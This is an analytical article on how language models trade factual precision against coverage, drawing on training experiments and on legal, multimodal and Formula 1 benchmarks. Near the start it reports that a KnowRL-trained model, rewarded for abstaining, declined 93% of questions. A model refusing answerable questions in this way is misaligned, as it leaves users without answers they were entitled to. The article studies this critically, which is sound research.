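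In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a model full credit for a long answer only if every claim had support, with small deductions for bad formatting and thin content. The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B before and after training. The last column is the product of the first two.

| Test | Claims per answer | Claim accuracy | Correct claims per answer |
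|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 28.7% → 75.7% | 4.8 → 6.1 |
| LongFact | 22.6 → 14.7 | 89.9% → 97.3% | 20.3 → 14.3 |
| Questions about a supplied document | 8.5 → 4.2 | 83.6% → 93.1% | 7.1 → 3.9 |

The original biographies were so inaccurate that the trained model could make half as many claims and still give a larger number of correct ones. On the other two tests, most claims were already correct, so making fewer claims removed many correct ones along with a few false ones. Frontier models are usually closer to the second case. A version of the training that ignored the model's reasoning did worse on biographies too, with only 2.7 correct claims per answer.

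Wang, Yang and colleagues then tried to restore the lost detail. Rewarding the model for answers more informative than the original model's did not increase the number of claims much. Rewarding it for making more claims did, but led to the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

A reward can even make declining to answer the best policy. KnowRL, a training method for short questions, gives 2 points for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 1 for declining. Compared with declining, a correct answer gains one point and a wrong one loses two, so by the threshold rule, declining has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds. When Amatya and colleagues tested the published KnowRL model on 500 questions, it declined 93% of them, while the original model declined 10%. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.0% to 5.7%, but the number of correct answers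 fell from nine to two.

### Rewards for accuracy and completeness together

To avoid this, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues combined several goals in one reward. If an answer has *T* claims, of which *F* have support, then

*reward = F ÷ (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer, otherwise 0)*

The three terms reward (1) precision, (2) detail, and (3) quality and relevance. The 1 added to the first term's denominator avoids division by zero, but it also favours the answer with more claims when two answers are equally precise. An answer with one claim, if correct, earns 0.50, while one with ten claims, all correct, earns 0.91. Even so, training with the precision term alone reduced claims per answer from 45.6 to 40.1, although supported claims rose.

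The main model, which had no separate reward for detail (λ = 0), made more supported claims than the original model and reduced unsupported claims from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. Adding a strong reward for detail raised supported claims from 29.0 to 44.2 with almost no loss of precision. However, GPT-4o rated the new answers better than the original model's only 45.7% of the time, so the extra detail reduced quality and relevance instead.

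In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (KLCF), researchers at Baidu had a model answer each question eight times before training it with their method. They checked the claims against Wikipedia and made a checklist of the important ones that were supported. During training, the model earned rewards for covering the checklist correctly and for making claims that a separate scorer rated as likely to be true. Because the checklist can contain only facts that the model produced at least once, the training mainly teaches it to combine in one answer facts it would otherwise spread across eight.

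The researchers varied the balance between the two rewards for Qwen2.5-14B. These results are for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages. Recall here is measured against a target of 32 supported claims rather than a list of points the answer needs to cover.

| Reward | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 43.5% | 66.1% |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% |
| Two-thirds checklist, one-third truthfulness | 49.0% | 69.5% |
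| Half checklist, half truthfulness | 55.2% | 68.1% |
| Truthfulness only | 72.4% | 36.9% |

Both mixed rewards raised precision and recall above the untrained model's. The mixture with higher precision had slightly lower recall, so a trade-off remained after training. Rewarding truthfulness alone gave the highest precision but nearly halved recall.

The Baidu researchers also write that rewards based on FActScore consistently sacrifice recall for precision, but their results are mixed. Training with such a reward lowered the model's recall from 66.1% to 53.2% on LongWiki but raised it from 61.4% to 63.4% on LongFact.

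### An independent check

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five training methods, including KnowRL and the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. They applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested the resulting models in the same way. None of the methods significantly improved on the original model in general. The only meaningful gain came from the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, which raised F1 on biographies by 0.017 after irrelevant claims were filtered out.

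Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that biography precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, while supported claims increased from 10.3 to 14.8. In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, precision rose only from 35.8% to 36.9%, and supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9. But they trained for only 400 steps, about 11% of the original number, and adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They acknowledge that this does not test the method itself. The result suggests that such limited training is not enough to reproduce the gains, but leaves open whether full training would.

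Their test of a finished model is better evidence that accuracy and coverage can rise together. They compared the published version of *FactAlign* with the model it was trained from, using 190 LongFact questions. Both measures improved modestly, with supported claims rising from 30.5 to 32.4 per answer and unsupported claims falling from 14.7 to 12.0. When they repeated the training themselves on a smaller model, without part of the original data, the combined score fell. Their study did not include KLCF, so the evidence for its larger gains comes from Baidu's own tests.

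## What the two measures show about models answering legal questions

The training experiments mostly used small models and questions about people or general knowledge. In a legal test at Thomson Reuters, Yu and colleagues made one of the few direct comparisons of larger models on professional questions, scoring five models separately on precision and coverage. They concluded that large general models give more complete answers, while smaller or specialised models give more precise ones. Later legal tests confirm that models differ in how precise and complete their answers are, but provide little evidence that legal training makes a model precise.

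### The Thomson Reuters test

Attorney editors wrote 224 questions about US law, each with a reference answer. The questions covered state and federal law, with more from places that have more lawyers, such as New York, California and Texas. A search system found relevant legal documents for each question, and every model received the same ones. The test therefore compares how well the models used the documents and does not measure their ability to find them.

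Yu and colleagues call their scoring method DeCE (Decomposed Criteria-Based Evaluation). An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored precision in three steps:

1. List the elements of the model's answer, such as legal principles, conditions, procedural steps and cited authorities. For each authority, note what the answer cites it for.
2. Compare each element with the whole reference answer, including the helpful part. Give it 1 if the reference answer supports it and 0 if not, or if in doubt.
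3. Divide the number of supported elements by the total.

A separate procedure scored coverage:

1. Turn the required part of the reference answer into a list of criteria.
2. Look for each criterion in the model's answer. Give it 1 if the answer satisfies it, even in different words or by implication, and 0 if not, or if in doubt.
3. Divide the number of satisfied criteria by the total.

Legal experts reviewed all 979 criteria that the judge had written. They changed 117, rejected seven and added 20. One criterion had accepted only two named decisions on the liability of towns and cities, and the experts widened it to accept any other relevant decision.

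The same judge also used the reference answer to give every answer an overall grade from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (excellent). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest average, 3.56, and 71.3% of its answers were graded excellent. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 3.42, with 60.7% graded excellent, and GPT-4o averaged 3.21. The specialised model, a version of Llama 3.1 70B that Thomson Reuters had trained further on legal texts, received the top grade for only 17.0% of its answers.

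The separate scores show a strength that these grades don't reflect. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 had a median coverage of about 1, so at least half of their answers included nearly every required point, but their median precision was only about 0.42. The legal version of Llama had the highest median precision, about 0.50, but lower coverage. GPT-4o and the much larger Llama 3.1 405B fell between these models on both measures.

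The instructions for the overall grade help explain why it followed coverage so closely. Under them, an answer could be excellent only if it contained all the required information. A complete answer with several doubtful points could still get a high grade, but a careful answer that lacked one required point could get at most a 3.

Coverage is also a coarse measure here. The average question had four to five criteria, so one missing point typically lowered an answer's coverage by 20 to 25 percentage points. A median near 1 means the better models usually found a few essential points in documents they had been given.

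### Agreement with legal experts

Four US legal experts, each with at least ten years' experience, checked the automatic scores. They gave overall grades to GPT-4o's answers, and rated precision and coverage for all five models' answers to 20 randomly chosen questions, or 100 answers in total. The headline result is that DeCE had a correlation of 0.78 with the experts, compared with 0.35 for the judge's single grades. (A correlation of 1 would be perfect agreement, and 0 would be none.)

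Both figures use an F2 score, which is calculated from the experts' ratings of precision and coverage and favours recall. DeCE produces the same kind of score, while a single grade is not designed to match it. The paper's appendix includes fairer comparisons. GPTScore, in the third column, is an older method in which a judge rates each quality against general criteria. It used the same judge and reference answers.

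| What the experts judged | DeCE | Single grade | GPTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| F2 from their precision and coverage ratings | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| Coverage alone | 0.80 | – | 0.56 |
| Precision alone | 0.69 | – | 0.69 |
| Overall grade | 0.46 | 0.59 | – |

The judge's single grade matched the experts' overall grades better than DeCE did. DeCE also had no advantage over GPTScore on precision. Its advantage was in coverage, where the judge had a list of specific points to look for. This fits the medical findings that LLM judges overlook omissions unless they check for one fact at a time.

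Yu and colleagues chose F2 partly because DeCE's coverage scores agreed with the experts better than its precision scores did. F2 gives more weight to coverage, so the 0.78 makes DeCE look somewhat better than it is. Only one expert rated each answer, so it is also unknown how closely two experts would have agreed.

### Differences between states and types of question

Averaged across the models, coverage was 0.98 and precision was 0.55 for answers about Ohio law. Answers about Texas and Florida law also scored well on both measures. Those about New York law had moderate coverage but a precision of only 0.38, and those about Minnesota and Massachusetts law were weak on both measures.

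Yu and colleagues interpret the New York result as a sign of unsupported or outdated citations. Another possibility is that New York has so many court decisions that a reference answer can list only a small share of the valid ones. The results for smaller states are even less reliable. The 224 questions were spread over the states and federal law in proportion to the number of lawyers, so a state such as Minnesota probably had only a few.

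Scores differed by type of question. Answers to questions about basic legal concepts had a coverage of 0.87 and a precision of 0.55, while answers to requests for a specific source had a coverage of 0.57 and a precision of 0.37. Problems that required complex legal reasoning were similarly hard. A basic concept has a standard explanation, which the model and the attorney editor are both likely to give. A request for a specific source leaves less room for an answer that is nearly right. The researchers suggest sending different types of question to different models.

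### What a precision of 0.42 means

Correct points that the editors had not listed also lower precision, so Gemini's score of 0.42 does not mean that 58% of what it wrote was false. To address this, Yu and colleagues propose letting the judge accept any decision that establishes the same rule as a listed one. They also propose having experts review the unlisted authorities that models cite most often and add the sound ones to the helpful part of the reference answer.

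Correct points that the reference answer doesn't list could even reverse the order of two models. Suppose a general model's answer has 12 elements and the reference answer supports five of them, for a precision of 0.42. A specialised model's answer has six elements and the reference answer supports three, for a precision of 0.50. If four of the general model's seven unsupported elements are correct, and one of the specialised model's three, then 75% of the general model's elements are correct and only 67% of the specialised model's. These numbers are invented, but the real gap of about 0.08 is small enough for something similar to have happened.

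The specialised model may also have had an advantage from its training, which the paper does not describe in detail. If the legal texts used in training included Thomson Reuters' own editorial material, the model could have learned to cite the authorities that the company's editors prefer. That would raise its precision without making its answers more truthful.

The comparison also does not isolate the effect of legal training. It included only one specialised model and left out the ordinary Llama 3.1 70B from which that model was made. The specialised model's higher precision could have come from the legal training, or the original model might already have had it.

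The data are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the test, and newer models have replaced all five of those tested. Thomson Reuters still uses the 224 questions, now with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, according to *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on the company's own language model. But the report's main results table combines the result with that of another document test, so it doesn't show whether newer models have the same split.

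### Summaries of long lawsuits

In a test of case summaries, most models were more precise than complete. In *GAVEL*, Dou, Mamut and Xu (2026) had 12 models summarise 100 civil rights lawsuits from the court documents and compared the results with legal experts' summaries. An LLM judge extracted and matched the details in both summaries for each of 26 checklist items, such as the filing date, the parties and the terms of any settlement. Precision is the share of details in the model's summary that match the expert's, and recall is the share of the expert's details that the model's summary contains.

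The table shows eight of the 12 models. The experts' summaries averaged 885 words.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Words per summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 55.3% | 59.1% | 476 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.4% | 59.3% | 56.9% | 559 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63.6% | 53.5% | 56.3% | 695 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 62.4% | 52.6% | 55.3% | 586 |
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 58.1% | 54.7% | 943 |
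| GPT-4.1 | 63.3% | 49.4% | 53.8% | 712 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 69.3% | 40.4% | 49.0% | 293 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 37.8% | 45.8% | 270 |

Precision was about ten points or more above recall for ten of the 12 models, all but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. F1 combines the two measures, so it hides the difference between them. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 have F1 scores within a point of each other, but Opus's precision is nearly eight points higher and GPT-5's recall is more than five points higher.

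Dou and colleagues conclude that models omit key information more often than they invent it. The gap between the two measures can't establish this, because both depend on the same matches. Suppose the model's summary has *a* details, the expert's has *r*, and *m* of them match. Precision is *m ÷ a* and recall is *m ÷ r*, so

*precision ÷ recall = r ÷ a*

The ratio of precision to recall depends only on how many details each summary has. If the model's summary has fewer details than the expert's, precision will be higher than recall, whether the model's unmatched details are false or just missing from the expert's summary.

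For the shortest cases, with documents of about 32,000 tokens (words or parts of words), GPT-5 wrote 960 words on average and the experts wrote 470. Its precision was 46.8% and its recall 62.6%. For the longest cases, of about 512,000 tokens, it wrote 840 words and the experts wrote 1,339. Precision rose to 63.1% and recall fell to 50.7%. GPT-5's precision was probably lower on the short cases because it mentioned many true details that the experts had left out, not because it was less truthful about them.

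The same reasoning helps explain why this test and the Thomson Reuters one seem to disagree about general models. The Thomson Reuters questions had only a few required points, and the models' answers included much more than those. A lawsuit can have dozens of relevant details, and on this test most models wrote much less than the experts did.

The decline in recall on longer cases is more informative than the gap. Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall fell from 63.6% on the shortest cases to 47.9% on the longest, and Gemma 3 27B's fell from 50.2% to 24.1%. The researchers had to cut the longest cases to fit some models, including Gemma, but Gemini could read all the documents. Gemini's summaries grew only from 405 to 560 words, while the experts' nearly tripled.

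Some of the omissions were serious. On a scale from 0 to 1, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.97 for matching the filing date but no more than 0.12 on its three worst items, all about settlements. Only eight of the 100 cases had settlement terms, and these usually appeared near the end of the documents. A reader who wanted to know how one of those eight lawsuits ended could easily have missed the settlement.

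Dou and colleagues also had models read the documents in pieces and update a list of details after each one. Recall was 28 points higher on average than in the summaries by the top five models, but the lists had more errors, and wrong details stayed on them once added. The best of these methods had an F1 of only 38.8%.

### Central errors and minor gaps

Recall gives a missing settlement no more weight than a missing detail of the same size elsewhere. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used weighted rubrics to separate central errors from smaller gaps. Fifteen practising attorneys wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law, spending about four hours on each. The rubrics averaged 9.4 criteria, each worth one, two or three points, and every rubric had at least one three-point criterion for the central legal conclusion.

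The researchers tested 13 models released between February and June 2026. Unlike the models in the Thomson Reuters test, these had to find their own sources by searching the web and a database of court decisions. The researchers reported two scores. The weighted score is the share of the available points that an answer earns, so it works like coverage weighted by importance. The all-pass rate is the share of answers that meet every criterion and cite only valid sources.

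Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest all-pass rate, 42.9%, with a weighted score of 85.4%. GPT-5.5 had an all-pass rate of 40.0% and a weighted score of 83.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 38.5% and 85.6%. The weakest model, GPT-5.4-mini, earned 68.0% of the points, but only 12.6% of its answers passed completely. Most neighbouring models, including the top three, were too close to rank with confidence.

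Over all the models, the answers divide as follows:

| Result | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Met every criterion, with valid citations | 27.2% |
| Met every criterion, but failed the citation check | 4.3% |
| Missed only one-point or two-point criteria | about 39% |
| Missed at least one three-point criterion | 29.5% |

Central errors therefore account for about 41% of the failures. The smaller gaps were often important too, because many of the lower criteria required a specific statute, rule or controlling decision. A weighted score of 85% could mislead a lawyer who saw nothing else, since the missing 15% was often more than minor detail.

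These results group failures by importance and don't distinguish false statements from omissions. An answer misses the central criterion whether it reaches the wrong conclusion or none at all. As with other rubrics, a false statement about something outside the rubric's criteria usually doesn't lower the score. Only the citation check resembles a measure of precision, and it is narrow and strict, because a single invalid link fails the whole answer.

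Three models failed one of the published questions, but a lawyer would need to do different work to repair each answer. In the question, a Virginia haulage company has leased two refrigerated trailers that no longer stay cold, and the manufacturer has gone bankrupt. The company asks whether it can stop paying the leasing firm. Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight authorities, all valid, but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 met every criterion but cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched the court decisions, and earned 76% of the points with three citations from the web.

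Search made a large difference to coverage. All 13 models did worse without any tools. Claude Opus 4.8's all-pass rate fell from 42.9% to 8.7%, and its weighted score fell from 85.4% to 63.0%. The near-perfect coverage in the Thomson Reuters test, where models were given the documents, is therefore a poor guide to how complete an answer will be when a model has to search or rely on memory.

Models with longer answers tended to have higher all-pass rates, with a rank correlation of about 0.7. A longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion, and the rubrics don't penalise padding. Drozdov and colleagues think the correlation mainly reflects the models' ability, and point out that GPT-5.5 came second with answers of about 990 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came third with an average of about 2,320 words. A comparison of 13 models can't establish whether they are right, but it does show that a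 complete answer need not be so long. The attorneys' own answers averaged 536 words. The researchers read the models' answers to the published questions and found that the extra length was mostly headings, background and explanations of undisputed points.

More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K2.6 used its tools 112 times per question and passed 15.5%, while Claude Opus 4.8 used its own 29 times.

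As in the Thomson Reuters test, difficulty depended on the type of question. Models passed 20.4% of the questions that required them to reconcile multiple or conflicting authorities, compared with 29.9% of the others. This gap remained after the researchers accounted for the length of the rubric and the number of sources needed. The all-pass rate ranged from 14.9% in family law to 44.2% in health law.

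The grading is better supported than in the earlier study. Three attorneys graded the same 341 rubric items, and the LLM judge agreed with the majority on 87.4% of them. The attorneys agreed with one another on 83.4%, so the single ratings in the Thomson Reuters test might have varied by a similar amount depending on who graded them.

### Does legal training make a model more precise?

A test of Chinese law offers some support for the division that Yu and colleagues described. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 18 models separately on legal accuracy and completeness, using 649 questions from legal consultations and examinations. Ten of the 13 general models scored higher on completeness than on accuracy. GPT-5.2 had the widest gap, with 37.8% for accuracy and 63.9% for completeness. LegalOne-8B, a small model trained for Chinese law, scored slightly higher on accuracy, with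 61.7% compared with 59.2% for completeness.

The support is weak, however. Five general models beat LegalOne on both scores, so a user who wanted accuracy would have done better with one of them. The other four legal models scored below 17% on both, probably because most were older and two were made mainly for other legal systems. The accuracy score also differs from precision because it gives points for stating the correct legal rules, so an answer that omits a rule loses accuracy as well. The two lead researchers also helped to develop LegalOne.

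Later work by Thomson Reuters suggests the opposite. In a study by Chen, Parker and colleagues, 35 attorney editors compared the company's new system, Thomson, with five systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. The editors wrote 2,009 legal requests like those they would make at work and saw two answers to each, without knowing which system wrote which. They rated each answer separately for legal soundness and for completeness, giving 100 points for yes, 50 for somewhat and 0 for no.

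| Competing system | Soundness: competitor | Soundness: Thomson | Completeness: competitor | Completeness: Thomson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.4 | 89.0 | 80.9 | 88.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.8 | 92.2 | 83.9 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6 | 87.4 | 82.8 | 89.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.9 | 85.7 | 82.2 | 87.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 86.4 | 88.0 | 80.1 | 89.6 |

Thomson's scores vary because each row covers a different set of requests. The systems scored nearly the same on soundness, but the specialised one scored 5 to 9.5 points higher on completeness. In the 2025 test, the company's specialised model had given the less complete answers.

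The company had an obvious interest in the result, and Thomson could search licensed legal databases and Reuters news while its competitors had only the web. When the researchers took away Thomson's legal tools, the editors preferred the full system's answers to legal requests 57% of the time and the reduced system's 24%. Much of the advantage in completeness may therefore have come from the databases rather than the model. The editors also judged each answer as a whole, without a list of required points, so they could have overlooked the same omissions as the model.

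The same report has a better test of the models themselves, with 53 legal questions that each required a long research report. Every model used the same research software. Factuality is the share of claims that the cited sources support, with half credit for partial support, so a correct claim does not lose credit for being absent from an expert's reference answer. Completeness is the score on a rubric that legal experts wrote for each question.

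| Model | Factuality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Thomson | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.82 | 0.69 |

Among the general models, Claude Opus 4.8 led on both measures. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 gave complete but less well-supported answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers were well supported but left out much more.

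The table also compares a specialised model with its own starting point, which the 2025 comparison did not, because Thomson Reuters made Thomson by training Qwen3.5 397B further. Completeness rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Factuality fell from 0.85 to 0.83, but with only 53 questions that drop may be noise. A smaller version of Thomson improved on its starting model on both measures, again more in completeness (0.71 to 0.81) than in factuality (0.84 to 0.87). The training covered much more than law, and the company was testing its own product. Even so, these results are better evidence about specialised training than the 2025 comparison, and they suggest that the main benefit of such training can be more complete answers.

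## Whether a model's precision and coverage hold from one test to another

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave some of the most complete answers in Thomson Reuters' 2025 legal test, but in Thomson Reuters' later comparison of long legal research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro left out far more than Claude Opus 4.8. The task, the sources and the model version all changed between the two tests, so any of them could explain the difference. Tests outside law suggest that a label such as "cautious" or "thorough" often won't still apply to a model on other work, in another language or after its next update.

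### Questions about pictures in FACTS Multimodal

In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) compared 15 models on four tests of factual accuracy from Google. One test, FACTS Multimodal, scores completeness and error separately. It has about 1,500 questions about images, such as which genus a photographed butterfly belongs to. According to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), 811 of these questions are private, and Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, runs the tests.

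Human annotators listed the relevant facts for each question and marked some as essential. An automatic grader then judges each answer on coverage and no-contradiction. An answer needs only half of the essential facts to pass on coverage. It passes on no-contradiction if nothing in it conflicts with the listed facts, common knowledge or the image. Accuracy is the share of answers that pass on both.

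Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 had similar accuracy (46.9% and 44.1%). Gemini passed on coverage more often (67.7% vs. 59.9%), while GPT-5 passed on no-contradiction more often (64.7% vs. 58.8%). Subtracting accuracy from each of the other two scores shows how the answers failed.

| Model | Passed both | Covered enough, but had a contradiction | No contradiction, but covered too little | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
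| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.9% | 20.8% | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.1% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 20.4% |
| GPT-5 | 44.1% | 15.8% | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 41.8% | 16.5% | 23.2% | 18.5% |
| o3 | 39.9% | 22.3% | 15.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.2% | 22.9% | 11.9% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 25.7% | 32.1% | 6.3% | 35.9% |

The 95% margins on accuracy are about 3.5 points either way, so the accuracy gap between Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 could be due to chance. If the margins on the other two scores are similar, a gap of more than about five points probably isn't due to chance, and the gaps on both scores are larger than that.

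On this test, the profiles barely changed between versions. Gemini 3 Pro was within two points of Gemini 2.5 Pro on both scores, and GPT-5.1 was equally close to GPT-5. But profiles can differ between models from the same company. Cheng and colleagues describe GPT models as precision-oriented, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored higher on coverage than on no-contradiction, as the Gemini models did.

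No-contradiction also differs from factual precision because a single mistake fails an answer, however many of its other claims are correct. One description of a mural contained all four essential facts but failed because it gave the artist's signature as white text on the mural, when it is black text underneath. A model that adds more detail has more chances to fail this way, even if each claim is just as reliable.

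The automatic grader is another source of doubt. Its estimates of how many essential facts an answer contained had a rank correlation of only 0.64 with human annotators' estimates. Its pass/fail verdicts had an F1, averaged over passes and fails, of 72.3% on coverage and 78.2% on no-contradiction. The grader tended to be too harsh. It passed only 64.2% of the answers that humans considered complete enough, and humans found no contradiction in 37% of the answers it failed for containing one.

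If those errors affected every model equally, they would narrow the gap between Gemini and GPT-5 rather than create it. But a grader that passes 64.2% of sufficiently complete answers, and a smaller share of the others, can't pass more than 64.2% of any model's answers. Only the three Gemini models scored above that on coverage. Either the sample that humans checked was unrepresentative, or the grader passed Gemini's answers more readily than other models' answers.

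### GAMUT's results by model

GAMUT, the test by Chen and colleagues at Meta, also asks about photographs, but a complete answer must meet about 15 checks. The last column below shows contradicted checks as a share of the checks the model addressed.

| Model | Met | Missing | Contradicted | Contradicted, out of those addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.2% | 29.2% | 4.1% | 5.8% |
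| Gemini 3 Flash | 54.9% | 28.5% | 4.5% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.1% | 30.5% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.2% | 32.6% | 5.2% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.3% | 38.6% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.5% | 42.0% | 4.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.4% | 43.2% | 4.9% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 29.7% | 54.3% | 3.4% | 7.4% |

The adjustment matters because a model can't contradict a check on a subject it never mentions. GPT-4o has the second-lowest contradiction rate in the table only because it left out more than half of the required content. Claude Opus 4.8 still has the lowest rate after the adjustment, so omissions alone don't explain its low rate.

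A model's balance of precision and coverage can change between versions. Opus 4.8 contradicted half as many checks as Opus 4.6 but omitted more. It met a smaller unweighted share of the checks, but its GAMUT score rose from 50.5 to 53.1 because that score penalises contradictions heavily and gives the most important checks extra weight.

On GAMUT, GPT-5.4 had more omissions than Gemini 3.1 Pro and slightly more contradictions, which doesn't fit the FACTS pattern. Changes in Google's models may explain part of this. Compared with Gemini 2.5 Pro, the only model in both tests, GPT-5.4 had fewer contradictions and more omissions, which does fit. Another possible reason is that GAMUT covers only the points on its list, while a mistake about anything fails an answer on FACTS. Gemini's extra detail could therefore lower its score more on FACTS.

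Chen and colleagues also rewrote the questions to name whatever was in the photograph, and ran 1,806 of them as text only. All the models scored higher. Opus 4.8 gained the least, 6.8 points, and fell from third place to fifth, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro and Opus 4.6. A model that misidentifies an object then contradicts many checks about it. Opus 4.8 may avoid this mistake more often than other models, an advantage it would lose when the question names the object. The published text-only results don't separate omissions from contradictions, so they can't confirm this.

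Gemini's lead could also come from the rubrics, which Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted. Using Claude as the judge can't rule this out, because Claude graded with the same rubrics. FACTS is a partial check because humans wrote its lists, and the Gemini models had the highest coverage there too. Their lead on picture questions is therefore probably real, though the Gemini drafts may have made it larger. To test this directly, researchers could have models from several companies draft rubrics for the same questions, then compare the resulting rankings.

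The lead doesn't carry over to the Thomson Reuters research reports, where Opus 4.8 was the more complete of the two. Opus was slightly more accurate in both tests.

### Formula 1 explanations in three languages

The rubrics in both picture tests depend on someone's idea of a complete answer. The Formula 1 test that Santillana published in June 2026 avoids this because the full list of facts comes from the race data. In each question, a model receives the timing data for part of a race and has to explain a decision, such as when a driver stopped for new tyres.

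The full set has 7,253 questions from 157 races. Six large models answered a sample of 207 in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Each cell gives precision, recall and F1, in that order, as percentages.

| Model | English | Spanish | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8 / 83.8 / 85.8 | 90.1 / 71.0 / 79.4 | 88.7 / 46.2 / 60.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.7 / 73.0 / 80.5 | 80.1 / 83.2 / 81.7 | 81.5 / 84.4 / 82.9 |
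| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.8 / 76.3 / 79.0 | 84.1 / 71.9 / 77.6 | 85.5 / 49.5 / 62.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 / 52.8 / 65.4 | 86.7 / 49.9 / 63.4 | 88.6 / 51.1 / 64.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 / 46.9 / 59.8 | 84.5 / 45.1 / 58.8 | 85.5 / 48.3 / 61.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 82.0 / 42.0 / 55.5 | 86.3 / 47.3 / 61.1 | 85.0 / 49.3 / 62.4 |

Grok 4.3 had the highest F1 in English but the lowest in Portuguese, where it was the most precise model. Santillana treats the Portuguese result as the main evidence that scoring on precision alone rewards saying little. However, the margins in Portuguese were small. Grok led GPT-5.5 on precision by a tenth of a point, and the bottom four models were within two points of one another on F1. Claude's Portuguese result is stronger evidence, because it was the least precise model but led on F1 by 18 points by covering much more.

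Claude's profile also reversed between languages. It was the most precise of the six models in English but the least precise and most complete in Spanish and Portuguese, and its answers grew from 8.2 claims in English to 11.7 in Portuguese. Grok's answers shrank from 8.9 claims to 4.3, which lowered its coverage but barely changed its precision. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed little between languages.

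The hosting platform's content filter rejected 71 of the English questions for Grok and DeepSeek, about a third of the sample, so Grok's lead over Claude in English compares scores based on different sets of questions. The filter can't explain Grok's decline from Spanish to Portuguese, because it removed only three questions in each language.

### A different prompt, task or subject

Recall might be low only because the prompt didn't ask for a complete answer. To test this, Santillana gave five of the models a second English prompt that asked for every fact the data supported.

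| Model | Precision, neutral prompt | Precision, "every fact" prompt | Recall, neutral prompt | Recall, "every fact" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.27 |

Mean recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47, and Grok went from first place to last. Santillana concludes that prompting isn't the cause of low coverage, and that the extra length didn't add the facts that mattered.

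I would be careful with this result. It would be strange for a model to state two-thirds fewer of the relevant facts because it was asked for all of them. The paper reports that its scoring software sometimes failed under heavy use and recorded zeros, which lowered coverage and once reversed a ranking until the author rescored the answers. A similar fault could have produced Grok's 0.27. The paper also mentions a loss of precision, but its figures show precision rising or holding steady for all five models.

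Changing the task can affect precision and recall as much as changing the prompt. DeepSeek scored above 0.75 on both when explaining single decisions in English, but its precision was 0.49 and its recall 0.42 when summarising a whole race.

The weather test used the same five models and 150 US forecast records per language. DeepSeek repeated its earlier pattern, with recall falling from 0.85 in English to 0.41 in Portuguese. Grok's recall was about 0.5 in English, Spanish and Portuguese, so the thoroughness it had shown in English on Formula 1 did not carry over to weather. Grok was the most precise model in all three languages but never had the highest F1 score.

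### How far to trust the Formula 1 study

The study has one author, a small sample and no human judge. On 120 explanations, its scores correlated at only 0.55 with those of a separate LLM judge. Replacing the GPT-based claim extractor with DeepSeek did not change the ranking of the systems. But the paper reports Gemini 2.5 Pro's English precision as 82.4% in the main results and 90.1% in a check of the extraction method. The higher figure would move it from third to first among the five models in that check.

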